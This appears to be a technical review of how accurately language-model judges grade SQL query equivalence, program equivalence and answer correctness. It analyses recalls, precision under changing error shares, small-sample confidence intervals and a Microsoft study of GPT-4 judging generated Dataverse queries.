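The researchers then fine-tuned Code Llama-13B, meaning that they trained it further on this particular task. They used 2,000 pairs of queries from the programming site LeetCode, half of them equivalent and half inequivalent. To summarise the result they took the geometric mean of the two recalls, which is the square root of their product. A coin-flipping judge, added here for comparison, shows a weakness in that measure:

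| Judge on Spider+DIN | Recall on "equivalent" | Recall on "inequivalent" | Geometric mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-13B, basic prompt | 0.997 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 0.896 | 0.238 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| After fine-tuning, with logical plans | 0.662 | 0.370 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Coin flip | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The version with logical plans has the highest geometric mean of the three Code Llama judges, but it scores below the coin flip. The geometric mean usefully penalises a judge that gives nearly everything the same label, but it also rewards a judge for balancing its guesses. By J, fine-tuning made the model slightly better at comparing queries, and adding the plans undid most of that gain.

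The fine-tuned model without plans also caught a smaller share of inequivalent pairs when the queries were harder. It flagged 10 of the 20 in Spider's "easy" class but only 12 of the 65 in the "extra hard" class, while its recall on equivalent pairs was about 90% in both. A judge that accepts a pair when it finds no difference would behave this way, because harder queries make differences harder to find but don't change its default verdict of "equivalent".

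### Two questions from one assignment

SQLEquiQuest lets us compare the same judge on groups of pairs with very different error shares. Question 1 asks for the ten batsmen who were caught stealing most often over their careers, and most of the students' queries are correct. Question 5 asks whether a path of three or more steps connects two named players in a network of teammates, and most of the queries are wrong. GPT-4 with the basic prompt graded them as follows:

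| | Question 1 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 102 | 10 |
| Inequivalent pairs | 8 | 59 |
| Correct acceptances | 68 | 9 |
| False alarms | 34 | 1 |
| Correct flags | 8 | 14 |
| Missed errors | 0 | 45 |
| Recall on "equivalent" | 67% | 90% |
| Recall on "inequivalent" | 100% | 24% |
| Precision on "equivalent" | 100% | 17% |
| Precision on "inequivalent" | 19% | 93% |

GPT-4 caught every error in Question 1, where its precision was low, but missed three-quarters of the errors in Question 5, where its precision was very high. Precision alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how well it detects errors.

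We can separate the two causes by giving each question's recalls the other question's error share. This is the precision of a flag in the four combinations:

| | Error share of Question 1 (7%) | Error share of Question 5 (86%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls from Question 1 | 19% | 95% |
| Recalls from Question 5 | 16% | 93% |

Nearly all of the gap in flag precision comes from the error share. Precision changes by more than 75 percentage points across a row, but by two or three down a column. The flags were about equally strong on the two questions, multiplying the odds of an error by 3.0 on Question 1 and by 2.4 on Question 5.

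Recall doesn't depend on the share of pairs that contain errors, so the missed errors have a different explanation. GPT-4 was much worse at recognising wrong queries on Question 5. The reference query for that question builds the network from two tables, follows paths through it recursively and returns a single true or false. With only two possible answers, a query with faulty logic can easily return the right one, so it is hard to think of a counterexample. GPT-4 also accepted pairs more readily on Question 5. It flagged 22% of them, compared with 38% on Question 1, although errors were about twelve times as common on Question 5.

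Both causes lower the precision of acceptances on Question 5. If Question 5 had the same recalls but Question 1's error share, 94% of acceptances would be correct instead of 17%. If it had Question 1's recalls, all acceptances would be correct at either error share, because the judge on Question 1 missed no errors.

Question 1 has only eight inequivalent pairs, so its perfect recall on them is compatible with a true rate as low as 63%. The rise in recall on equivalent pairs from 67% to 90% could easily be chance, since Question 5 has only ten of them. The pairs within a question also share one reference query, so GPT-4 could repeat the same mistake many times if it misread that query. Even so, the fall in recall on inequivalent pairs from 8 out of 8 to 14 out of 59 is much too large to be sampling luck alone.

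A test with known labels can therefore estimate a judge's recalls, at least for queries about as hard as those in the test. It can't estimate the judge's precision in use, because precision also depends on the share of inequivalent pairs, which is set by whoever assembles the test. According to *SeQLean* (2026), *VeriEQL*'s Calcite set has 393 equivalent and 4 inequivalent pairs, while its set from the research literature has 35 and 29. If GPT-4 had the same recalls on these sets as it did with the basic prompt on Spider+DIN, about 5% of the pairs it flagged as inequivalent would be inequivalent in the first set, and 81% in the second.

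Known labels are also hard to get in large numbers. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) tests a refuter on 26,665 query pairs, too many to check by hand, so the number of equivalent pairs is unknown. Counting the counterexamples the tool finds isn't enough to calculate its recall, which also requires the total number of inequivalent pairs.

### What formal checkers can handle

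Formal checkers would be a natural source of labels if they could read the queries. Singh and Bedathur counted the pairs on which two of these tools could return a verdict, whether right or wrong:

| Tool | Calcite | Spider+DIN | SQLEquiQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLSolver | 232 of 232 | 412 of 574 | 151 of 499 |
| VeriEQL | 119 of 232 | 206 of 574 | – |

SQLSolver covers all of Calcite, 72% of Spider+DIN and 30% of the students' queries. The students' queries may be closest to what people write when they aren't writing for a checker. These percentages also overstate how useful SQLSolver is, because it gives wrong verdicts on some of the pairs it accepts as input, for instance when one query returns its columns in a different order.

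GPT-4 can judge any pair, but it was less accurate on those that the formal tool, SQLSolver, couldn't handle. On the 412 Spider+DIN pairs that SQLSolver handles, GPT-4 gave 375 correct verdicts, or 91%. Its best prompt produced about 481 correct verdicts across all 574 pairs, so it got at most 106 of the other 162 right, or 65%. An average over the whole set would therefore overstate the accuracy of a judge used only on the pairs that a formal checker can't handle.

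Even a prover can wrongly label two queries equivalent if its software has a bug. Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs*, report that SQLSolver "proved" two queries equivalent that were not. One always returns false, while the other indirectly compares two true-or-false fields and returns true when both are true.

Coverage has improved since then. In *Logos*, Ke, Li and Li (2026) tested formal tools on 389 pairs from optimiser tests, standard benchmarks and real applications. SQLSolver solved 64.0% of them, a prover called QED 54.8% and an older one called Cosette 12.9%. The paper's own tool, also called Logos, solved 86.9%. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol to decide whether the queries are equivalent, but accepts the verdict only if the model's proof passes a check by a separate program. To show that two queries are equivalent,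 the proof must cover every valid database. To show that they are not, the model generally has to supply a database and prove that one query can return a result on it that the other cannot.

Logos took a median of one hour on the cases it solved, compared with 1.7 seconds for SQLSolver. Logos judged 243 pairs equivalent and 95 inequivalent, and left 51 without a verdict. Its main difference from an ordinary LLM judge is that it gives no verdict when the model can't support its opinion, so the user sees a missing answer rather than a false alarm or a missed error.

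### Whether the bias persists in newer models

There is little evidence on newer models. *SQLGovernor* (2025) states that LLM judges are still biased towards answering "equivalent" and struggle with complex queries, but it bases the claim of bias on earlier work rather than a new test.

Mang and colleagues tested GPT-5 while looking for bugs in database systems. Their method runs two equivalent queries on the same system and reports a bug if the results differ, so it needs a supply of pairs that really are equivalent. A language model writes candidate pairs, and either a formal prover or GPT-5 decides which to keep. The researchers checked samples of the verdicts by hand:

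| Checker | Acceptances that were correct | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Formal prover | 20 of 20 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-5's rate of one wrong acceptance in twenty was too high for the bug search. When the researchers used it in place of the prover and collected 20 bug reports, all 20 were false. In one, GPT-5 had accepted as equivalent a pair in which the first query returns every row and the second returns rows where a field is "greater than or equal to itself, or less than itself". That condition fails when the field is empty (NULL), though it sounds as if it always holds. Real bugs are so rare in mature database systems that nearly every difference in results came from a pair that GPT-5 should have rejected.

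GPT-5's precision was 95% on "equivalent" and 50% on "inequivalent", which resembles the familiar pattern. These figures don't show whether it is biased towards accepting or rejecting, because the researchers sampled from its verdicts and not from pairs with known labels. If it accepted 950 of every 1,000 candidates, the same precisions would give a recall of 97% on "equivalent" and 34% on "inequivalent", a strong bias towards accepting. If it accepted only 500, the recalls would be 66% and 91%, a bias towards rejecting. The samples are also tiny. With 5 correct rejections out of 10, the true precision on "inequivalent" could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

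In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judge 492 generated queries from the question and the schema alone. The researchers labelled a query correct only if it matched a human-written reference on ten test databases. They measured separately how often the judges accepted correct and incorrect queries, along with Youden's J. Performance varied across single judges, and small committees that accepted a query only if every member agreed let fewer wrong queries through. Some judges were therefore accepting errors that others caught, but this varied by model and was not a single shared bias.

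Such a committee also moves the threshold, because each added member can only raise recall on "inequivalent" and lower recall on "equivalent". Two judges, each with recalls of 0.90 on "equivalent" and 0.80 on "inequivalent", would together have recalls of 0.81 and 0.96 if their mistakes were independent. If they tended to overlook the same differences, as two models might with an empty field, the second judge would catch fewer of the errors the first missed.

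## Tests on programs and answers, and what tilts a grader toward one label

Most of the early SQL judges leaned towards "equivalent". Many judges of programs lean towards "inequivalent", and some change direction from one test to another. The direction depends on the model, how researchers build the pairs, how hard the problems are and which system wrote the outputs.

### Programs that look different

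Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs. They built the pairs in six ways, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs:

- C programs. Deleting code that has no effect gives an equivalent pair, and deleting code that has an effect gives an inequivalent one.
- CUDA programs, which run on graphics chips. For an equivalent pair, a compiler writes the same calculation in two ways, for example with its loops in a different order. An inequivalent pair consists of two different calculations.
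- Assembly programs, which are short lists of processor instructions. A tool searches for faster versions of a program. A version that the tool proves correct gives an equivalent pair, and one that fails a test gives an inequivalent pair.
- Python programs with different algorithms, from programming contests. Two accepted solutions to a problem count as equivalent, while an accepted and a rejected solution count as inequivalent.
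- Python programs with renamed variables.
- Python programs with both different algorithms and renamed variables.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of all pairs but only 59.0% of the CUDA pairs. The researchers give separate recalls for CUDA and assembly:

| Model | CUDA: recall on "equivalent" | CUDA: recall on "inequivalent" | CUDA: J | Assembly: recall on "equivalent" | Assembly: recall on "inequivalent" | Assembly: J |
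|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% | 0.18 | 69.5% | 99.5% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 94.0% | 0.22 | 57.5% | 99.0% | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% | 62.0% | 0.25 | 49.5% | 90.5% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 99.0% | −0.01 | 68.5% | 62.0% | 0.31 |

For CUDA, 16 of the 17 models had higher recall on "inequivalent" than on "equivalent", and for assembly 15 did. Li and colleagues attribute this to heavy restructuring, which makes equivalent programs look very different. GPT-4o labeled nearly every CUDA pair "inequivalent" but leaned slightly towards "equivalent" on assembly, so the same model's bias can change with the type of program.

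The choice of CUDA pairs also inflates recall on "inequivalent". Two different calculations usually look different, so a judge that called every pair of dissimilar programs inequivalent would catch nearly all the inequivalent pairs. It would also mislabel most of the equivalent ones, which is roughly what GPT-4o did. High recall on these inequivalent pairs is weak evidence that a model can spot a subtle error. The assembly pairs are a fairer test, because the equivalent and inequivalent pairs come from the same search for faster versions.

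Most of o3-mini's mistakes on CUDA programs were false alarms, but in a small follow-up it missed real errors. It had correctly accepted as equivalent two programs that multiply a matrix by a vector. One splits the work among parallel threads that share data, and needs two commands that make the threads wait for one another. Li and colleagues made two broken versions by deleting one command or the other, so that threads could read data too early or overwrite data still in use. Each broken version looked almost identical to the working one, and o3-mini accepted both, flagging them only after a hint about the missing commands. Two pairs are too few to establish an error rate.

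### Programs that look alike

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, tested language models on near-identical programs on a larger scale with the CETBench benchmark. They applied up to five small edits to pairs of Python contest programs. Some edits preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable everywhere, while others break it, such as renaming the variable in only some places. They then ran the programs on the contest's tests to confirm the effect of the edits.

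The table compares two kinds of program pairs. "Edited copies" are pairs that began as identical programs. "Different solutions" are pairs of unedited programs for the same problem, either both correct or one correct and one incorrect.

| Model | Edited copies: recall on "equivalent" | Edited copies: recall on "inequivalent" | Different solutions: recall on "equivalent" | Different solutions: recall on "inequivalent" |
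|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% | 30.5% | 79.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% | 72.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% | 70.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% | 53.8% | 85.2% |

Mistral-7B accepted almost every edited copy, broken or not. GPT-5.1 caught 93% of the broken copies but accepted only about half of the pairs of different correct solutions. Its J on different solutions is 0.39, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.40, so it is stricter than GPT-4o on these pairs but no better at distinguishing equivalent from inequivalent ones. The smaller GPT-5-nano has a J of 0.58.

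Some of GPT-5.1's strictness may be justified. The prompts left out the problem description, which states the inputs a program has to handle. Two correct solutions can behave differently on an input that the problem rules out, such as an empty list, and a judge can't know to ignore that input without the description.

A flag can also be correct for the wrong reason. Oza and colleagues read the models' explanations for pairs of solutions that used different algorithms and that an edit had made inequivalent. In many cases the model answered "inequivalent" because of the harmless difference in algorithms and overlooked the edit that had broken the program.

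Fine-tuning on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs made Mistral-7B much better at this task. Its recall on broken copies rose from 0.2% to 77.0%, while its recall on harmlessly edited copies fell from 98.0% to 87.5%. J rose from about zero to 0.65, far more than changing the threshold alone could produce.

### Programs written by people

Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, used contest programs that people had written in C++, Java and Python. They counted two solutions that passed all the tests as equivalent, and a passing and a failing solution as inequivalent. These are the results for seven of their nine models on pairs of Python programs, with 500 pairs for each label:

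| Model | Recall on "equivalent" | Recall on "inequivalent" | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 86.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 60.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 51% |

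The first four models lean towards "inequivalent" and the last three accept nearly everything. The paper describes the Llama models in one passage as favouring "inequivalent", but its results show the reverse for Llama-3.1-8B. The biases were similar when the two programs were in different languages. The researchers found no significant difference between the two recalls across all nine models, although a test on so few models could have detected only a large difference.

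Code Llama-13B accepted almost every pair in Singh and Bedathur's SQL tests but flagged most pairs here. Both the programs and the prompts differed, so either could explain the change.

The table also shows that a judge can get about 50% accuracy by giving nearly the same answer every time. When the two labels are equally common, accuracy is the average of the two recalls, so J is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 50% therefore means a J of zero, but it doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-13B have almost the same accuracy, although the first accepts nearly everything and the second flags about three-quarters of the pairs. Llama-3.2-3B has recalls of 0.54 and 0.53 for the two labels on C++ pairs.

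None of these three models can distinguish the labels, but their accuracies would differ widely on a sample with few errors. If 5% of the sample were errors, the same recalls would give Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 93% and CodeLlama-13B 32%.

### Harder problems

As the contest problems became harder, GPT-o4-mini's recall fell by about 28 percentage points on both equivalent and inequivalent pairs. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of inequivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. J fell from 0.78 to 0.21, so the model became much worse at telling equivalent pairs from inequivalent ones. Because the two recalls fell by similar amounts, the added difficulty did not clearly tilt the model toward either label.

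Many of the model's mistakes involved details of how the programs run. In one case, it correctly identified that both programs looked for prime factors but missed that only one of them divided out each factor after finding it. The model was also more likely to accept a pair of programs with similar structure, even after the researchers accounted for the correct label and the difficulty of the problem.

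Some of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. Sun and colleagues ran the model three times on 900 pairs and examined the 81 it got wrong at least twice, which were 35 false alarms and 46 missed errors. They sided with the model in 17 cases. In four of these, the programs really did differ, but the contest's tests had missed it. In the other 13, the problem allowed several correct answers, so two accepted programs could print different ones. Such programs are inequivalent by the strict standard, though either would do for a user who needs any correct answer. All 17 would count as false alarms, which suggests that about half of the 35 came from faulty labels.

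When a judge has no reference answer, a problem's difficulty can affect its recall on correct answers differently from its recall on wrong ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. The judges saw only the question and the proposed answer. They recognised more of the correct answers on easier problems, but their recall on wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

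Two other judges, which reason at length before giving a verdict, also caught more wrong answers on easier problems. GPT-o4-mini is a reasoning model too, which may help explain why difficulty affected both of its recalls.

The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were grading. On hard problems, they were more likely to make a mistake in their own solution and reject a correct answer. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms in the hard group. A trusted reference should prevent many of these errors, because the judge no longer has to find the answer itself.

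### Stronger generators

Recall on wrong answers depended heavily on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Differences in problem difficulty probably don't explain this, because the researchers compared the generators only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found that weaker generators more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or failed to give a final answer. A stronger generator's wrong answer was more likely to follow consistently from an early mistake, such as a missed case, which makes it more convincing.

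A better generator can therefore lower the precision of flags in two ways, by making errors rarer and by making the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose half of the weaker model's answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the stronger model's, and the judge flags 5% of correct answers from either. For 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Weaker generator, 68% recall on wrong answers | Stronger generator, if recall stayed at 68% | Stronger generator, 17% recall |
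|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 340 | 68 | 17 |
| False alarms | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Precision of flags | 93% | 60% | 27% |

The lower error share divides the odds that a flag is correct by nine, and the lower recall divides them by another four. Adjusting only for the error share would give a precision of 60%, more than twice the true figure. A team that replaces its generator would therefore need to remeasure the judge's recalls.

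Filtering out the answers that a judge rejects also helps weaker generators more than stronger ones. On fairly easy maths problems, filtering with GPT-4o as the judge narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

### Judges that resemble the generator

Qwen2.5-72B may also have missed Qwen3-32B's errors because the two models come from the same developer and make similar mistakes. Lu and colleagues studied this possibility with 37 models and nine benchmarks, comparing how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

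Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only accepted answers, was usually smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

To measure resemblance directly, the researchers converted the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their content, then calculated how close each generator's solutions were to each judge's. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. A judge that would make the same mistake itself may well accept the answer. But strong models may also write similar solutions because they are often right. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' errors are harder to catch, so the correlation can't fully separate the effect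 of resemblance from that of strength.

In two Qwen families, training models to reason made self-checking less useful. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than versions without this training, although they became better at judging other families' answers. Self-checking may have become less useful because newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

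Judging raised accuracy more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. Checking a Sudoku solution is much easier than finding one, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

### Lenient judges of feedback

The judges in *Beyond Consensus* leaned strongly towards acceptance, with typical recalls of over 96% on valid feedback and under 25% on invalid feedback. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect student programs, and the same models judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. The judges' task differed from equivalence grading because they had to decide whether a plain-English comment correctly described a problem in a program.

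A judge that recognised exactly 96% of valid comments and 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

The first of two remedies the researchers tested was a minority veto, which lets a few judges overrule the rest. The best version flagged a comment if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still recognised 95.5% of the valid ones. But more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch them. The researchers also needed labelled comments to choose the threshold of four.

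The second remedy used regression to correct the estimated share of valid comments. If g is the true share from one generator, the share that a judge approves should be:

approval rate = g × recall on valid comments + (1 − g) × (1 − recall on invalid comments)

Suppose a judge with recalls of 0.96 on good comments and 0.25 on bad ones approves 93% of a generator's comments. Solving for g, the share of comments that are good, gives (0.93 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 86%, so the approval rate overstates that share by about seven percentage points. The denominator, which is the judge's J, is only 0.21, so a one-point change in the approval rate moves the estimate by almost five points.

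The full method jointly estimates the quality of all 14 generators and both recalls of all 14 judges, using human labels as anchors. Without labels, its estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for five generators, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. The best minority veto's largest error was 2.8 points.

The regression estimates how many comments are invalid, not which ones, so it can improve a comparison between generators without helping a student who has received a wrong comment.

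### Mathematical answers

A correct mathematical answer can fail a check because of how it is written. For example, 1/√2 and √2/2 are the same number but different text. Rule-based checkers find the final answer in a response and compare it with a reference, so they can reject a correct answer that they can't find or interpret.

Zhou and colleagues allowed for this when they labelled their maths answers. If a tool called Math-Verify rejected an answer or couldn't read it, they tried other matching tools and two language models. Rechecking only the rejections recovers correct answers in unusual formats, at the risk of accepting a few wrong ones.

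Language models can make the same mistake. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, tested judges that saw the question, the reference answer and a model's response. They warn that judges with a weak grasp of mathematical equivalence may reject correct answers in unfamiliar notation. They also found judges making the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers, on questions where the form of the answer matters. For example, if a question asks for 6/8 in its simplest form, the answer "6/8" should be marked wrong even though it equals the reference, 3/4.

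The paper reports accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall on one label, instead of the two recalls. These figures still show which way a judge leans. If F1 refers to the label "correct", as the results suggest, then:

F1 = 2C / (2C + M)

Here C is the share of all answers that the judge correctly accepts, and M is the share it misjudges. On the maths questions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 63.9% and an F1 of 34.9%, so M is 36.1% and C is 9.7%. For the best judge, which the researchers had trained for this task, C is 33.5%. At least 33.5% of the answers must therefore be correct, so GPT-4o accepted at most 29% of the correct answers and rejected at least 81% of the wrong ones.

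Qwen3-30B-A3B had a similar accuracy, 59.7%, but a much higher F1, 62.4%. By the same reasoning, it accepted at least 73% of the correct answers and flagged fewer than half of the wrong ones. It therefore leaned toward accepting answers, the opposite of the other model's tendency.

These recalls are probably much lower than they would be on ordinary answers. The researchers removed answers on which three smaller models had agreed, kept mainly disputed cases for the test, and asked the judges for a verdict without any reasoning.

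Training on different notations for the same answer raised the F1 of Liu and colleagues' mid-sized judge from 79.8% to 82.8% across all subjects. They also used their judges to reward other models during training. These models improved more than those rewarded by Math-Verify, which may sometimes have withheld the reward for a correct answer in an unexpected format.

The format of the judge's reply can also tilt the results. In *Beyond Consensus*, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match the comment they referred to. A comment needed eight of the 14 votes to count as valid, so each missing vote made it more likely to count as invalid. Repairing the replies cut the missing share to 3.5% and the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8.

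Li and colleagues instead gave unusable replies a random label, and Zhou and colleagues counted each one as half an acceptance and half a rejection. Both rules pull the two recalls towards 50%.

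## The Microsoft study of SQL generated in a business system

The SQL tests described so far used pairs from public benchmarks, rewrite rules and student assignments. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 as a judge of queries generated for the company's business software. GPT-4's precision was 0.95 when it judged pairs equivalent and 0.64 when it judged them inequivalent. The test was small, and most of that gap comes from its mix of equivalent and inequivalent pairs.

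### The data and the pipeline

Dataverse is the data platform behind Dynamics 365, Microsoft's family of applications for sales, finance and order management. Zeng and colleagues began with 77 questions in ordinary language, each with a reference query. A GPT-based system received each question with information about the schema and wrote its own query. People then compared each generated query with its reference and labelled 56 pairs equivalent and 21 inequivalent. The researchers don't report who did the labelling or how often the labellers agreed.

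The paper is also unclear about which standard of equivalence the labels follow. It describes them as judgements of logical equivalence, but later says that this part of the work was aimed more at practical, or weak, equivalence. Flagging a pair like the two restaurant queries as inequivalent would be correct under logical equivalence but a false alarm under weak equivalence.

The grading pipeline has three steps:

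- Preprocessing puts dates, times and filters into a standard form.
- A string check accepts a pair if the two texts match exactly, or if their components match as sets.
- GPT-4 judges the pairs that don't match. Its prompt explains that the queries are for Dataverse and warns that a filter on a list of options can take more than one equivalent form.

Running GPT-4 three to five times on each pair removes only mistakes that vary from run to run. If GPT-4 overlooks the same empty field every time, it gives the same wrong verdict three times and the pipeline accepts that verdict as final. Zeng and colleagues consider stability, the share of pairs on which the runs agree, more important than the usual scores, but they give no figure for it.

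The model was GPT-4-0314, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as 26 March 2026. Its scores don't show how well a current model would do, but scores depend on the counts in the same way for any judge.

### The counts behind the scores

Zeng and colleagues report rates without counts. For a set of up to 77 pairs, only one combination of whole numbers reproduces all four rates to four decimal places:

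| | Judge accepts | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly equivalent | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Truly inequivalent | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 44 | 14 | 58 |

The scores for "inequivalent" therefore rest on 11 pairs and 14 flags. The last column below gives 95% intervals, which show the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result:

| Score | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
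| Precision on "equivalent" | 42 of 44 | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Recall on "equivalent" | 42 of 47 | 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| Precision on "inequivalent" | 9 of 14 | 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.84 |
| Recall on "inequivalent" | 9 of 11 | 0.82 | 0.52 to 0.95 |

GPT-4 might catch anywhere from barely half to nearly all of the inequivalent queries. That interval easily includes the 0.67 it scored on the Spider+DIN pairs.

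These are Wilson intervals. For x successes in n cases, with p = x / n and z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on samples this small. For 9 of 11, it gives an interval of 0.59 to 1.05, though recall cannot exceed 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of language models and found that its intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian method.

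*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for single rates in small samples. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the 11 inequivalent pairs or the 14 flags.

### The missing pairs

The table covers 58 pairs, but the researchers labelled 77. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain the difference. If the 58 come from the 77, the table omits 9 of the 56 equivalent pairs and 10 of the 21 inequivalent ones. If 19 pairs had been dropped at random, about five would have been inequivalent, and the chance of ten or more would have been less than 1%.

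The researchers may have left out pairs on which GPT-4 kept changing its verdict. Their algorithm can return "Unstable" instead of a label, although five runs with two possible answers always produce a majority. Leaving out unstable pairs would make GPT-4 look better, because those pairs are probably the hardest. This is a guess, and the pairs may be missing for an unrelated reason.

If GPT-4 had got all 19 missing pairs wrong, its recall would have been 75% (42 of 56) on equivalent pairs and 43% (9 of 21) on inequivalent pairs. If it had got them all right, recall would have been 91% and 90%. The precision of its "inequivalent" verdicts could have been anywhere from 39% to 79%.

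### How much of the gap comes from the mix

Of the 58 pairs, 19% are inequivalent. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend measuring a classifier's recalls once and then calculating its precision for any mix of cases, using the same formula as the one given earlier for judges. With GPT-4's two recalls held fixed, the results are:

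| Error share | Precision on "equivalent" | Precision on "inequivalent" |
|---|---|---|
| 19%, as in the 58 scored pairs | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 27%, as in all 77 labelled pairs | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 50%, equal numbers of each label | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The last row can be checked with 100 pairs of each kind. The judge would accept about 89 of the equivalent pairs and flag 11, and it would flag about 82 of the inequivalent pairs and accept 18. About 89 of the 107 acceptances and 82 of the 93 flags would be correct, so the inequivalent label, which had the lower precision in the published results, would have the higher precision.

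A judge that was equally good at both labels would have produced much the same gap in precision. GPT-4 was right on 51 of the 58 pairs, or 88%. If it had been right on exactly 88% of each kind, its precision on this mix would have been 0.97 on "equivalent" and 0.63 on "inequivalent". GPT-4's "inequivalent" verdicts are still stronger evidence than its "equivalent" ones, because an "inequivalent" verdict multiplies the odds that a pair is inequivalent by 7.7, while an "equivalent" verdict multiplies the odds of equivalence by 4.9.

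The reversal at equal numbers of equivalent and inequivalent pairs is less certain than the narrowing of the gap, because it depends on GPT-4's recall on "inequivalent", which was measured on 11 pairs. If the true recall were 0.95, the top of its interval, precision would be 0.95 on "equivalent" and 0.90 on "inequivalent", so "equivalent" verdicts would still be slightly more precise. If it were 0.52, the figures would be 0.65 and 0.83.

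More inequivalent pairs would have made the estimate of recall on them more precise. Brabec and colleagues advise against matching a test set to the real mix of cases, because a rare class then has too few examples to measure its recall well. If 29 of the 58 pairs had been inequivalent, a recall of about 0.82 would have had an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.92.

Zeng and colleagues consider the weaker scores on "inequivalent" tolerable for debugging, because their text-to-SQL system produces few wrong queries.

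### What the string check settled

The scores for the string check do cover all 77 pairs. It accepted 31 of the 56 equivalent pairs and none of the 21 inequivalent ones:

| | Texts match | Texts differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly equivalent | 31 | 25 | 56 |
| Truly inequivalent | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 31 | 46 | 77 |

Zeng and colleagues estimate that the check can avoid around half of the calls to GPT-4. In the table, 31 of the 77 pairs never reach the model, which suggests a saving of 40%. Their estimate seems to come from the 55% of *equivalent* pairs that the check settles.

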